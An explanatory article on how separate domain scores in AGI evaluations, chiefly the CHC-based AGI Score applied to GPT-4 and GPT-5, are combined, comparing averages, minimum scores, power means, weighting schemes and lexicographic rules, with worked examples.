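# Should strength in one ability offset a zero in another? Compensatory and non-compensatory scores of AI generality

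## How separate abilities are combined into one AGI score

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system whose mental abilities are about as broad as a person's. There is no agreed test for it. In one approach, which borrows from intelligence testing, researchers test a system separately in several broad abilities, or domains, such as mathematics and long-term memory, and then combine the domain scores into one number or one yes-or-no answer. How they combine the scores can decide the result.

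If a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in a tenth, averaging the ten scores gives it 90 out of 100. Using its lowest score instead, on the view that a general intelligence can't be missing anything important, gives the same system 0. Which number describes the system better depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another, and people who work on measuring AGI disagree about that.

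### Where the domains come from

Much of this argument starts from a proposal that takes its domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities. Psychologists derived it using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* describes three levels, with more than 80 narrow abilities (such as associative memory) at the bottom, about eight broad abilities (such as fluid reasoning and processing speed) above them, and a single general ability, *g*, at the top. The review *Giftedness* gives 16 broad abilities for an updated version of the model. The case for *g* rests on the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different cognitive tests correlate positively across a population.

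John Horn and John Carroll still disagreed about *g* when their work was given a joint name, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts how the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the name with them in 1999 for practical reasons. Horn thought *g* was a statistical abstraction, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological but allowed that it could turn out to be a mathematical artifact. Critics have also called the support for the theory circular, since test authors designed their batteries around it and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew considers that complaint out of date and cites a later analysis, across six test batteries, that supported the theory's classification of 65 out of 66 tests. He helped to develop some of those batteries and is also a co-author of the AGI proposal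 described next. CHC theory lists abilities and describes how they go together in people, but it has no formula for adding up the scores of an AI system.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It derives ten domains from the CHC broad abilities, leaving out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch. Each domain counts for 10% of the total, to favor breadth. The AGI Score is the sum of the domain scores and runs from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

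The framework divides each domain's ten points among narrower abilities. Mathematics has five parts worth two points each, from arithmetic to calculus. Long-term memory storage has four points for linking new information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. Its sample questions cover things like the name of a person the system "met" yesterday and a grocery list from an earlier conversation. The framework is a set of task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed dataset, so people can grade a system by hand and reach somewhat different scores. A system can earn at most ten points in a domain, even if it performs far better than an educated adult.

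Hendrycks and colleagues published these results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to understanding and composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
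| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems, planning, working out what others think | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sound and images in attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent access to stored knowledge, without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
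| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple cognitive tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Multiplying a domain's points by ten converts them to a percentage, so GPT-5 scores 40% in working memory and 100% in mathematics. The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58, a figure that still appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* and in one sentence of the paper's current version.

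These results are from 2025, and developers have since surpassed both models. OpenAI, for example, is now on GPT-6. The two profiles are still useful for comparing scoring rules because they cover all ten domains using the same tests, and because GPT-5 scored zero in all three parts of long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework shows scores for only these two models.

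Other researchers still build on the table, and in one case the results depend heavily on the memory scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) represents a frontier AI model with two numbers, one for fluid reasoning and one for accumulated knowledge, by pooling GPT-5's domains into two groups. The knowledge score is 66% with the two long-term memory domains and 96.7% without them. The overall estimate for the AI model, relative to a human baseline, is 54% with those domains and 72% without them.

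### Jagged profiles

A system's profile is the full list of its separate domain scores. Hendrycks and colleagues call GPT-5's profile "jagged", meaning very high in some domains and very low in others.

The word "jagged" was used slightly differently before that. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The experimenters called this a "jagged technological frontier". A footnote in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) repeats an attribution of "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In that older sense, performance is uneven across similar tasks, which is a problem for users because they can't predict it. A jagged profile is uneven at a coarser level, between whole domains.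 One kind of unevenness can occur without the other. For example, a model might solve one algebra problem, fail a very similar one, and still have a high score in mathematics.

The ten domain scores already hide some of the unevenness between abilities. GPT-5's 4 out of 10 for memory retrieval combines four points out of six for fluency with zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). The scoring is therefore compensatory within domains as well as across them.

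How scores are combined usually matters less for people than for machines. People's abilities tend to be positively correlated (the positive manifold), so someone with excellent reasoning and vocabulary rarely has no long-term memory at all, and an average across domains gives a fair idea of the individual scores. There is no comparable guarantee for machines. OpenAI, for example, has produced a system that gets full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

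### Scores and verdicts

An aggregation rule is the formula or condition that turns a profile into one result. A compensatory rule, such as the average, lets a gain in one domain make up for a loss in another. Under a non-compensatory rule, such as the minimum, high scores in other domains cannot offset a low score in one.

The result can be a score, such as 57%, or a yes-or-no verdict on whether the system is AGI. Turning a score into a verdict requires choosing a pass mark, which can matter as much as the formula. For example, the system with nine perfect domains and a zero averages 90%, so it passes if the mark is 90% and fails if it is 91%.

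Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at 100%. Because each domain's score is capped, the average reaches 100% only when every domain does, so strength in one domain can't offset weakness in another at that threshold. Averaging the scores and taking the minimum therefore classify the same systems as AGI, but they can give different scores to systems that fall short. A system that scores 100% in nine of the ten domains and zero in the other gets 90% under the average and 0% under the minimum.

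An evaluator can judge whether a system is AGI without a combined score, by requiring a pass in every domain or in a stated number of them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, compares systems with a sample of people on ten faculties, and one of its example profiles shows a system above the human median in all ten. An evaluator can also publish the profile without a total. Hendrycks and colleagues, who do calculate a total, recommend reporting the profile alongside it. In practice, a single number is quoted more widely than a list of ten, so the rule used to calculate it matters.

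### What changes with the rule

The method of combining scores affects how much progress GPT-5 appears to have made over GPT-4. The average rises from 27 to 57, but the minimum stays at zero because both models score zero in memory storage. The number of domains in which the model earns at least half the points rises from two to five. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a score that penalizes uneven profiles, and this score rises from 7 to 24, based on an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.

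All of these calculations are correct, but each leaves out information. A score of zero doesn't show that in two years OpenAI's models went from 0 to 7 out of 10 in on-the-spot reasoning and from 0 to 6 in auditory processing. But someone who hears only "57%" can't tell that one of the ten ability scores is zero, and might reasonably assume the system is slightly more than half as capable as an adult at everything.

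The rule also affects which improvements raise the overall score. Suppose a developer could add three points to GPT-5's profile, either in auditory processing (from 6 to 9) or in memory storage (from 0 to 3). The average rises from 57 to 60 in both cases. The minimum stays at 0 if the points go to auditory processing, but rises to 30 if they go to memory storage, which then ties with speed for the lowest score. Fourati simulates the same improvement in memory and finds that the coherence score also rises substantially.

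The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking, but only when each system is better than the other at something. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no sensible rule, meaning one in which a higher domain score never lowers the result, can put GPT-4 ahead. At worst the two tie, as they do under the minimum. A reversal does occur between the system with nine perfect domains and a zero and a system that scores 60 in all ten. The average puts the uneven system ahead, 90 to 60, while the minimum puts it behind, 0 to 60. A buyer or regulator reading a league table would get opposite impressions depending on the rule, which the table might not mention.

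At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Users would have to decide which abilities count, what level of performance is enough, and how to treat a system that is superb at most of those abilities and bad at one or two.

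Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines the common argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The argument can succeed if AGI is defined by task performance and the chosen tasks are broad enough. It fails under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which also uses a well-educated adult as the standard but requires parity across the whole profile, meaning a pass mark in every domain. The results differ because "many" only requires a count of tasks and does not specify how many are enough.

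Aguilera Briones scored all the definitions alone, and the evidence about systems dates from 2024 and 2025, so it can't settle anything about Astra. The logical point doesn't depend on the scoring or on that evidence. Aguilera Briones also observes that CHC theory provides a fixed list of abilities, but whoever applies the theory to machines chooses the weights and the aggregation rule.

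## What it means for one ability to compensate for another

Compensatory rules differ in their trade-off rate between domains. This rate is the number of points a system must gain in domain B to keep its total score unchanged after it loses one point in domain A.

### Trade-off rates

Suppose an evaluator averages two domains, and a system scores 10 out of 100 in memory storage and 90 in mathematics. Its average is 50. If the memory score falls to 9, the mathematics score has to rise to 91 to bring the average back to 50. One point in mathematics offsets one point in memory storage, whatever the two scores are. The same is true if the average includes eight more domains, since their scores don't change.

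The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and then takes a root (the square root for two scores, the tenth root for ten). In this example it is √(10 × 90) = 30. If memory falls from 10 to 9, mathematics has to rise ten points, from 90 to 100, to keep the mean at 30, because 9 × 100 equals 10 × 90. If memory had started at 50, a rise of less than two points in mathematics would have offset a one-point fall in memory.

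The minimum is 10. If memory drops to 9, so does the minimum, and no improvement in mathematics can raise it. Mathematics could fall from 90 to 10 without changing the minimum.

The table shows how many points mathematics would have to gain, starting from 90, to make up for a one-point fall in memory:

| Fall in memory | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 89 | 1 | 1.0 | No gain is enough |
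| 50 to 49 | 1 | 1.8 | No gain is enough |
| 20 to 19 | 1 | 4.7 | No gain is enough |
| 10 to 9 | 1 | 10 | No gain is enough |
| 5 to 4 | 1 | 22.5, which would exceed 100 | No gain is enough |
| 1 to 0 | 1 | No gain is enough | No gain is enough |

The geometric mean behaves much like the average when the two scores are close, and much like the minimum when one of them is near zero. For very small changes, its trade-off rate is the score in B divided by the score in A, which is 9 when the scores are 10 in A and 90 in B. Offsetting the loss of a whole point of memory takes slightly more, ten points, because the rate rises as memory falls.

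The average and the geometric mean both belong to a family of formulas called power means, which differ only in an exponent, p, that sets how much one ability can compensate for another. Fourati, whose coherence score draws on this family, calls p the "compensability exponent". For small changes, the trade-off rate is the ratio of the two scores, B over A, raised to the power 1 − p. If A is 10 and B is 90, the rate is 1 for the average (p = 1), 9 for the geometric mean (p = 0) and 81 for the harmonic mean (p = −1). As p falls further, the rate keeps growing and the power mean approaches the minimum.

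### Four types of rule

Psychologists and decision theorists distinguished compensatory from non-compensatory rules long before anyone applied them to AI. Researchers had usually modeled people's judgments as weighted sums, which are compensatory. In 1970 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn tested two non-compensatory alternatives, the conjunctive and disjunctive models, and found that they fit some decisions better.

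A conjunctive rule requires an adequate value on every attribute. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, gives the example of choosing airplane pilots. High intelligence can't make up for poor vision, so recruiters set a minimum for vision and reject anyone below it. A disjunctive rule uses only the best value. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, suggests that success in professional football may depend on a player's best skill, such as kicking or throwing, while success in obstacle-course running may depend on the runner's worst skill.

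Another rule, called lexicographic, works like alphabetical order. In *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021), a person ranks the attributes by importance and picks the option that is better on the most important one. The second attribute matters only if the options tie on the first. No amount of the second can make up for a shortfall in the first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* points out.

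Three made-up systems show how far apart these rules can be:

| System | Memory | Mathematics | Average | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 90 | 55 | 20 | 90 |
| Y | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Z | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

The average, which is compensatory, ranks them X, Y, Z. Ranking by the lowest score, which is conjunctive, gives Y, X, Z, and ranking by the highest gives X, Z, Y. A lexicographic rule that puts memory first gives Z, Y, X, even though Z can't do any mathematics, and Z would still come first with a memory score of 51. If the evaluator sets pass marks instead, only Y passes when 40 is required in both domains, and only X passes when 80 in either domain is enough.

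A disjunctive rule makes little sense as a test of general intelligence, because a system could pass on one ability alone. A lexicographic rule would need an agreed ranking of the domains by importance, and neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Fourati proposes one. The serious candidates are therefore compensatory and conjunctive rules.

Einhorn argued, according to Ogilvie, that a conjunctive strategy suits decisions in which wrongly accepting something has serious consequences. The evidence that people judge this way is mixed. The conjunctive model did better than the weighted sum when Einhorn's students chose jobs for themselves, but the two did about equally well when students and faculty assessed applicants for graduate school. Ogilvie then asked people to rate 40 job applicants from six scores each, and varied how serious a bad hire would be. Overall, the weighted sum matched the ratings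 better. The conjunctive model matched them about as well in some conditions, but never clearly better.

These experiments are about how people do combine information, so they can't settle how anyone should score an AI system. The point about consequences still seems to apply, though. A regulator deciding whether a system may work unsupervised has more reason to insist on a minimum in each domain than a researcher tracking progress from year to year.

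### A stricter definition

Ogilvie writes Einhorn's conjunctive model as a weighted sum of logarithms, which amounts to multiplying the scores. But multiplication, like the geometric mean, still lets a gain in one score offset a loss in another, although a loss in a low score takes a larger gain to offset. Researchers have therefore used "non-compensatory" both for firm cut-offs and for formulas that only penalize uneven profiles.

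Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, defines the term much more strictly. A comparison between two options may depend only on which attributes favor each option, never on by how much. Even ranking systems by their minimum score fails that test, because the sizes of the gaps can change the result. Suppose system A scores 10 in memory and 90 in mathematics, while system B scores 50 in both. B has the higher minimum. If A's memory score rises to 40 and B's mathematics score falls to 30, B still leads in memory and A still leads in mathematics, but A now has the higher minimum, 40 against 30.

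Fishburn also proves that a consistent ranking on this strict basis must be lexicographic if each attribute has at least three levels that make a difference. Preferring whichever AI system wins in more domains can produce a cycle. Suppose system A scores 90, 60 and 30 in three domains, system B scores 60, 30 and 90, and system C scores 30, 90 and 60. Then A beats B in two domains, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two.

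A later paper, *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (multi-criteria decision making), proposes four variants of Fishburn's definition. Its reviewer thought the ultimate aim was a scale that orders rules by how compensatory they are, and that this was still a long way off. Fourati's exponent orders power means in this way, but it doesn't cover lexicographic rules or counts of domains passed. Fourati uses "non-compensatory" more loosely than Fishburn, for rules under which poor performance on any critical dimension limits the overall result. The minimum is non-compensatory in this looser sense, which is the usual one in discussions of AGI.

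### When one question needs two skills

Psychometrics, the study of mental testing, uses the same terms somewhat differently. Item response models estimate people's skills from their right and wrong answers to individual questions, or items. When a question involves two skills, the model needs an assumption about whether strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

Tamano and Mochihashi (2026), in *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation*, give the example of solving (1/5)x + 3/10 = 2x. A student has to know how to handle both fractions and equations, and someone with only one of these skills will get stuck. A non-compensatory model is appropriate here. It works out a separate probability of success for each skill and multiplies them:

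P(correct) = σ(a₁(z₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(z₂ − b₂))

In this formula z₁ and z₂ are the student's two skill levels, b₁ and b₂ are the levels of difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ measure how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker students. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A compensatory model adds the skills together first, with a single difficulty b:

P(correct) = σ(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ − b)

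Suppose each a is 1 and each difficulty is 0. One student has a skill level of 0 in both fractions and equations, and another has +3 in fractions and −3 in equations. The compensatory model gives both students a 50% chance of success. The non-compensatory model gives the balanced student 25% and the uneven one about 4.5%. If the uneven student improved at fractions without limit, the compensatory probability would approach 100%, but the non-compensatory one would never exceed 4.7%, the chance of getting the equation part right.

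Data can partly settle which model is right for a given question, since the two predict different patterns of answers. The choice of model often makes little difference to the estimated skills. Tamano and Mochihashi cite earlier studies in which both models gave very similar estimates, and in one of them the gap disappeared as the correlation between the skills increased. But they also cite a 2018 study by Buchholz and Hartig, who generated answers from a non-compensatory model and then fitted a compensatory one. The compensatory model badly underestimated the stronger skill of people who were high in one skill and low in the other. That makes sense, because these people get many questions wrong due to their weak skill, and a model that adds the skills together attributes some of those errors to the strong one. People with uneven skills are the human counterpart of a jagged profile, so this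 case matters most for AI.

Unlike an item response model, which predicts performance on individual test items, an AGI score summarizes performance across domains. GPT-5's domain scores average 57%, but this doesn't mean it will succeed at 57% of tasks that require both mathematics and long-term memory. It might fail all of them. Whoever designs the score decides whether strength in one domain offsets weakness in another.

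The two kinds of compensation do overlap in the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many of their tasks draw on several abilities at once. Understanding a movie, for example, requires visual processing, auditory processing and working memory. GPT-4 scored zero in visual and auditory processing, and also on the visual and auditory parts of working memory. A missing ability can therefore lower a system's score in more than one domain, and an average reflects some of that loss even though it lets a point gained in one domain offset a point lost in another.

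### Weights, correlations and workarounds

Unequal weights, which people sometimes treat as a solution to the problem of compensation, usually only change how much of one ability is needed to offset a lack of another. If memory counts twice as much as mathematics, it takes two points of mathematics instead of one to make up for a lost point of memory. Only an extreme weight stops mathematics from offsetting memory at all. If both domains run from 0 to 10 in whole points, and the evaluator multiplies memory by 11 before adding mathematics, even ten points of mathematics can't make up for one point of memory. The resulting ranking is the same as under a lexicographic rule with memory first.

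That example depends on the length of the scale as well as on the weight. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) cites the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa for the related point that weights express preferences over a particular range of scores and aren't context-free measures of a domain's importance. Reynolds treats whether a trade is acceptable as a separate question, which depends on what the score is for. For a hypothetical law firm deciding whether to use an AI research assistant, a citation in a final memo that doesn't lead to a real source is a "red line" that no number of correct statements elsewhere can offset. A weighted sum of the same system's abilities may still be fine as a general description.

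Compensation is also easy to confuse with correlation between abilities. A correlation, such as the positive manifold in people's test scores, is a pattern across a population, whereas the scoring formula sets the rate at which one ability offsets another. Even if the domain scores of all AI systems rose and fell together, a one-point gain in one domain would still offset a one-point loss in another when the scores were averaged.

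Compensation in the score is most easily confused with a workaround, in which a system uses one ability or an outside tool to do the job of a missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds "capability contortions" and describe two. One uses working memory, in the form of a long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), in place of long-term memory storage. Instead of remembering a software project from last week, the model rereads the whole project every time. They argue that this is inefficient and expensive, that it can overload the model's attention, and that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

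The other workaround uses external search in place of accurate recall. A model that tends to invent facts can look them up first, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides the model's inability to reliably recall what it learned in training, and its lack of a memory that it can update with private conversations and new experiences. Search can be extended to private documents, but they consider database lookup a poor substitute for learning from experience.

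A workaround changes what a system can do, while a compensatory rule changes only its total score. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a model has no long-term storage but manages a week-long project by rereading its files each morning. If the evaluator tests storage without the files and reports the minimum, the model gets 0 despite its workaround. Now suppose the system with nine perfect domains has its zero in storage and has no files or notes to use instead. Its average is still 90%, but its skill in mathematics doesn't help it recall a grocery list that a user dictated yesterday.

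An evaluator who lets a system use workarounds during the tests can raise its scores on individual abilities, and so change both the average and the minimum. Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid this by testing for specific underlying abilities, so that a system can't pass by using what they call "compensatory strategies". A more lenient evaluator might count search as a legitimate part of the system. If search earned GPT-5 all four of the points it lost for hallucinations, its average would rise from 57 to 61, but its minimum would stay at 0 because of memory storage. If the evaluator also gave it five of the ten points for storage because it can reread old conversations, the average would reach 66 and the minimum would rise to 30, its score for speed.

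## The equal-weight average

The AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues is the simplest compensatory rule. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, each between 0 and 100, then

AGI Score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

One extra point in any domain adds a tenth of a point to the total, whether that domain is the system's best or its worst.

### Reasons to average

Equal weights reward breadth. Even a system that is brilliant at mathematics scores only 10 if it can do nothing else, so a developer who wants a high score has to work on most of the abilities on the list.

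The average also responds to progress in any domain, up to the cap on each domain's score. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so no later model can beat it there. The minimum changes only when the weakest domain improves. GPT-4 scored zero in on-the-spot reasoning, memory storage, visual processing and auditory processing, so its minimum would have stayed at zero until OpenAI had improved all four. Even Fourati, who wants to replace the average, considers the minimum too sparse to be practical for this reason.

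Because the score is a sum, readers can trace any change to specific domains. Of the 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, reasoning accounts for 7, mathematics and auditory processing for 6 each, reading/writing and visual processing for 4 each, working memory for 2 and general knowledge for 1. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed added nothing, although each has a tenth of the weight. Equal weights therefore don't give every domain an equal influence on comparisons. As Reynolds notes in the 2026 paper on benchmark inferences, components with equal weights can still make unequal statistical contributions if some vary more than others.

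Averaging dilutes measurement errors too. Suppose the errors in ten domain scores are independent, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the error in the average has a standard deviation of only 10/√10, or about 3.2 points. The benefit shrinks if the errors tend to go in the same direction. If the errors in any two domains have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation for the average is about 7.4 points, not much better than for a single domain.

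The domain scores could share errors if, for example, one lenient person graded all ten. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that companies sometimes train models on material very similar to the tests, which could inflate scores in many domains at once. They advise evaluators to make small changes to the tests, such as rephrasing questions, and see how the model performs.

Anyone with the ten domain scores can check the total by hand. The formula has no exponent to choose and no special treatment for zeros. The choice of weights is still a judgment. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever makes such judgments should disclose them, and Hendrycks and colleagues do.

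### The authors' own caveats

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that weights other than theirs could be reasonable. They provide the total for convenience but warn that it could mislead, because a simple sum can hide failure in a bottleneck ability, one that holds back the whole system. For example, they write that a system with an AGI Score of 90% but a zero in long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limits what it can do. They therefore advise reporting the profile alongside the total.

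Fourati objects to the average mainly because a system could look general while lacking an essential ability. Hendrycks and colleagues had already raised much the same problem, so the disagreement is mostly about the remedy. They keep the average and print the profile next to it, whereas Fourati changes the formula.

The abstract of *A Definition of AGI* follows this advice fairly well, since it names long-term memory storage as a critical deficit just before it gives the two totals. The formula fits poorly with the paper's comparison of a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, because it gives the weakest domain the same one-tenth weight as the strongest.

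### What a total guarantees

Because each domain score is capped at 100, the total limits how low any one score can be. If a system's total is T, its ten domain scores add up to 10T. Nine of those scores can add up to at most 900, so the tenth must be at least 10T − 900, whichever domain it is.

| AGI Score | Lowest possible score in any domain | Most domains that could be at zero |
|---|---|---|
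| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 99 | 90 | 0 |
| 95 | 50 | 0 |
| 92 | 20 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 1 |
| 80 | 0 | 2 |
| 57 | 0 | 4 |

A system can total as much as 90 with a zero in any one domain. Above 90, the lowest possible score in a domain rises by ten points for each additional point of the total, so a total of 100 requires full marks in every domain. The AGI Score is therefore compensatory as a measure of progress but not as a definition of AGI.

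Hendrycks and colleagues say that endpoint represents mastery of everything they test, which is more than a college degree implies, so people may be tempted to accept a slightly lower score as AGI. Each point they take off the threshold lowers the guaranteed minimum in each ability by ten percentage points. A system that scores 95 could have only half the points in memory storage, and one that scores 90 could have none.

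A threshold of 95 is still much stricter than a pass mark of 50 in every domain. A system that scores 94 in all ten domains would fall short of 95, while one with nine perfect scores and a 50 would reach it.

The guarantee is weaker for the narrower abilities within a domain. If an ability is worth w of the 100 points, a system can lack it completely and still score 100 − w. Avoiding hallucinations is worth four points, so a system could fail every hallucination test and still score 96. Planning is worth one point, so a system could score 99 without it.

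The more domains there are, the less a zero in one of them lowers the average. With n domains, a system with one zero can still average up to 100(n − 1)/n, which is 90 with ten domains, 95 with twenty and about 98.2 with 57.

### Averages without a cap

If domain scores have no upper limit, even a very high average is compatible with a zero. Researchers ran into this problem with a set of 57 Atari video games that they used to test the general competence of game-playing programs. They usually reported a human-normalized score, on which random play is 0% and a human benchmark is 100%:

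(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A program can score far above 100% on this scale. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, also reported a capped version, in which anything above 100% counts as 100%. These are some of the programs they compared:

| Program | Uncapped mean | Capped mean | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 5,662% | 89.9% | 51 |
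| R2D2 (bandit) | 5,462% | 96.9% | 54 |
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 100% | 57 |
| R2D2 | 4,622% | 94.3% | 52 |
| NGU | 3,422% | 95.1% | 51 |

MuZero ranks first without the cap and last with it. It scored 27,469% in *Beam Rider* but did no better than random play in *Venture*. *Beam Rider* alone adds 482 percentage points to the uncapped mean, so MuZero would have averaged almost five times the human level even with zeros in the other 56 games. With the cap, no game can add more than 1.75 points. MuZero's capped mean implies that it averaged only about 4% in the six games where it didn't beat the human benchmark.

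*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022), a paper on game-playing programs, objects that a capped score doesn't show how good a program is at a game once it has passed the human level. Agent57 leads on the capped score but scores lower than MuZero on the uncapped mean and median. This limitation matters to someone who wants the strongest player, but the paper accepts that the capped mean can reflect generality, which is what an AGI score is supposed to measure.

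Agent57's training also shows that the last part of a capped average can be slow to gain. The program passed the human level in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames of play, which puts its capped mean at 89% or more. It took 78 billion frames to pass the human level in *Skiing*, the last of the 57. It therefore got about nine-tenths of the score from the first 6% of the training. The abilities that AI systems still lack may or may not develop as slowly, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that nine-tenths of the work is done.

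### Changing the weights

If memory storage matters more than the other domains, an obvious fix is to give it more weight. Reynolds (2025) begins *From Checklists to Clusters* by objecting to equal weights. A system that scores 90% in speed and zero in memory storage gets nine points for the pair, the same as a system with those scores reversed. Reynolds argues that these failures aren't equivalent, because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while one that retains nothing between sessions can't build on its experience and so lacks something essential to general intelligence.

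Reynolds proposes weighting each domain by its centrality, meaning how much it contributes to keeping the whole set of abilities working. Ideally, researchers would measure this by experiment. They could weaken one ability in an AI system and see how far the others fell, or strengthen it and see whether performance became more stable. Until they have those results, Reynolds would calculate each domain's weight from two other sources:

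weight = λg + (1 − λ)s

Here g reflects how closely the ability is tied to the general factor in human test scores, and s is a judgment about how much other abilities depend on it. Reynolds sets λ between 0.6 and 0.9, so most of the weight comes from the human data. The paper gives one set of weights as an illustration that others can revise. Applied to GPT-5's profile, they give this result:

| Domain | GPT-5's score | Reynolds's weight | Points with equal weights | Points with Reynolds's weights |
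|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90 | 13% | 9 | 11.7 |
| Reading and writing | 100 | 12% | 10 | 12.0 |
| Mathematics | 100 | 13% | 10 | 13.0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70 | 14% | 7 | 9.8 |
| Working memory | 40 | 12% | 4 | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 7% | 4 | 2.8 |
| Visual processing | 40 | 8% | 4 | 3.2 |
| Auditory processing | 60 | 8% | 6 | 4.8 |
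| Speed | 30 | 6% | 3 | 1.8 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **57** | **63.9** |

Under the illustrative weights, memory storage counts for 7% of the total instead of 10%, and GPT-5's total rises from 57 to about 64. The system with nine perfect domains and no memory storage rises from 90 to 93. Reynolds objects to equal weights partly because they are too lenient about a zero in memory, but the illustrative weights are even more lenient.

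This is partly because CHC theory treats storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Reynolds splits it in two and gives each half 7%, so the pair has 14% instead of the 20% under equal weights. The human data are also a poor guide to this question. They show how abilities vary together among people, nearly all of whom can form lasting memories, so they don't show what happens to a mind that can't. Reynolds acknowledges that these correlations are a substitute for experiments on cause and effect.

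Putting more weight on memory storage would increase the penalty for a zero there. If it counted for half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32, and the system with nine perfect domains would score 50. But a system that could store memories and do nothing else would also score 50. Only a weight of 100% on memory storage would bring the first two systems to zero, and then the other domains would not count.

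Reweighting and non-compensation therefore address different objections to the equal-weight average. Reweighting lets some domains count more than others, but a high score in one domain can still offset a zero in another. Taking the minimum prevents this, but it treats all ten domains as equally essential.

Reynolds sometimes conflates the two, for example in saying that 95% on speed won't compensate for 40% on storage. With the illustrative weights it does, at least partly, because those scores together add 8.5 points to the total, as much as scoring about 65% in both domains.

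Reynolds also recommends publishing the equal-weight and centrality-weighted scores side by side. A gap of more than ten points would indicate a jagged profile for which the weights matter, and a gap of less than five would mean equal weighting had done essentially no harm. GPT-5's gap is about seven points. The system with nine perfect domains has no long-term memory storage, but its gap is only three points, so by this standard equal weighting would have done essentially no harm.

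Reynolds adds a stronger safeguard with a separate stability score, based on whether a system's profile keeps its shape when conditions change, whether the system retains what it learns for up to a week, and whether it corrects its mistakes. Reynolds combines the three parts with a geometric mean because Reynolds thinks strength in the others can't fully offset weakness in one. Scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.54, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary average, and a system that retained nothing would score near zero. Reynolds suggests that regulators could set thresholds for both the weighted ability score and the stability score.

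Another framework puts half the weight on one domain. In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, Donvito and Lieto (2026) score a system's generality in four cognitive domains and one sensorimotor domain, which covers touch, smell and movement. Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1.

Generality = 0.5 × (average of the four cognitive scores) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

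Donvito and Lieto justify the large sensorimotor weight with research on embodied cognition, which holds that thinking is rooted in perception and action. Large language models get full marks in the cognitive domains and zero in the sensorimotor one, for a total of 0.5. With five equal weights, which they report as a check, the total would be 0.8. The weights don't affect the ranking of the systems in the paper, because all of them score zero in the sensorimotor domain. The formula leaves out memory storage, so lacking it doesn't lower a system's generality score.

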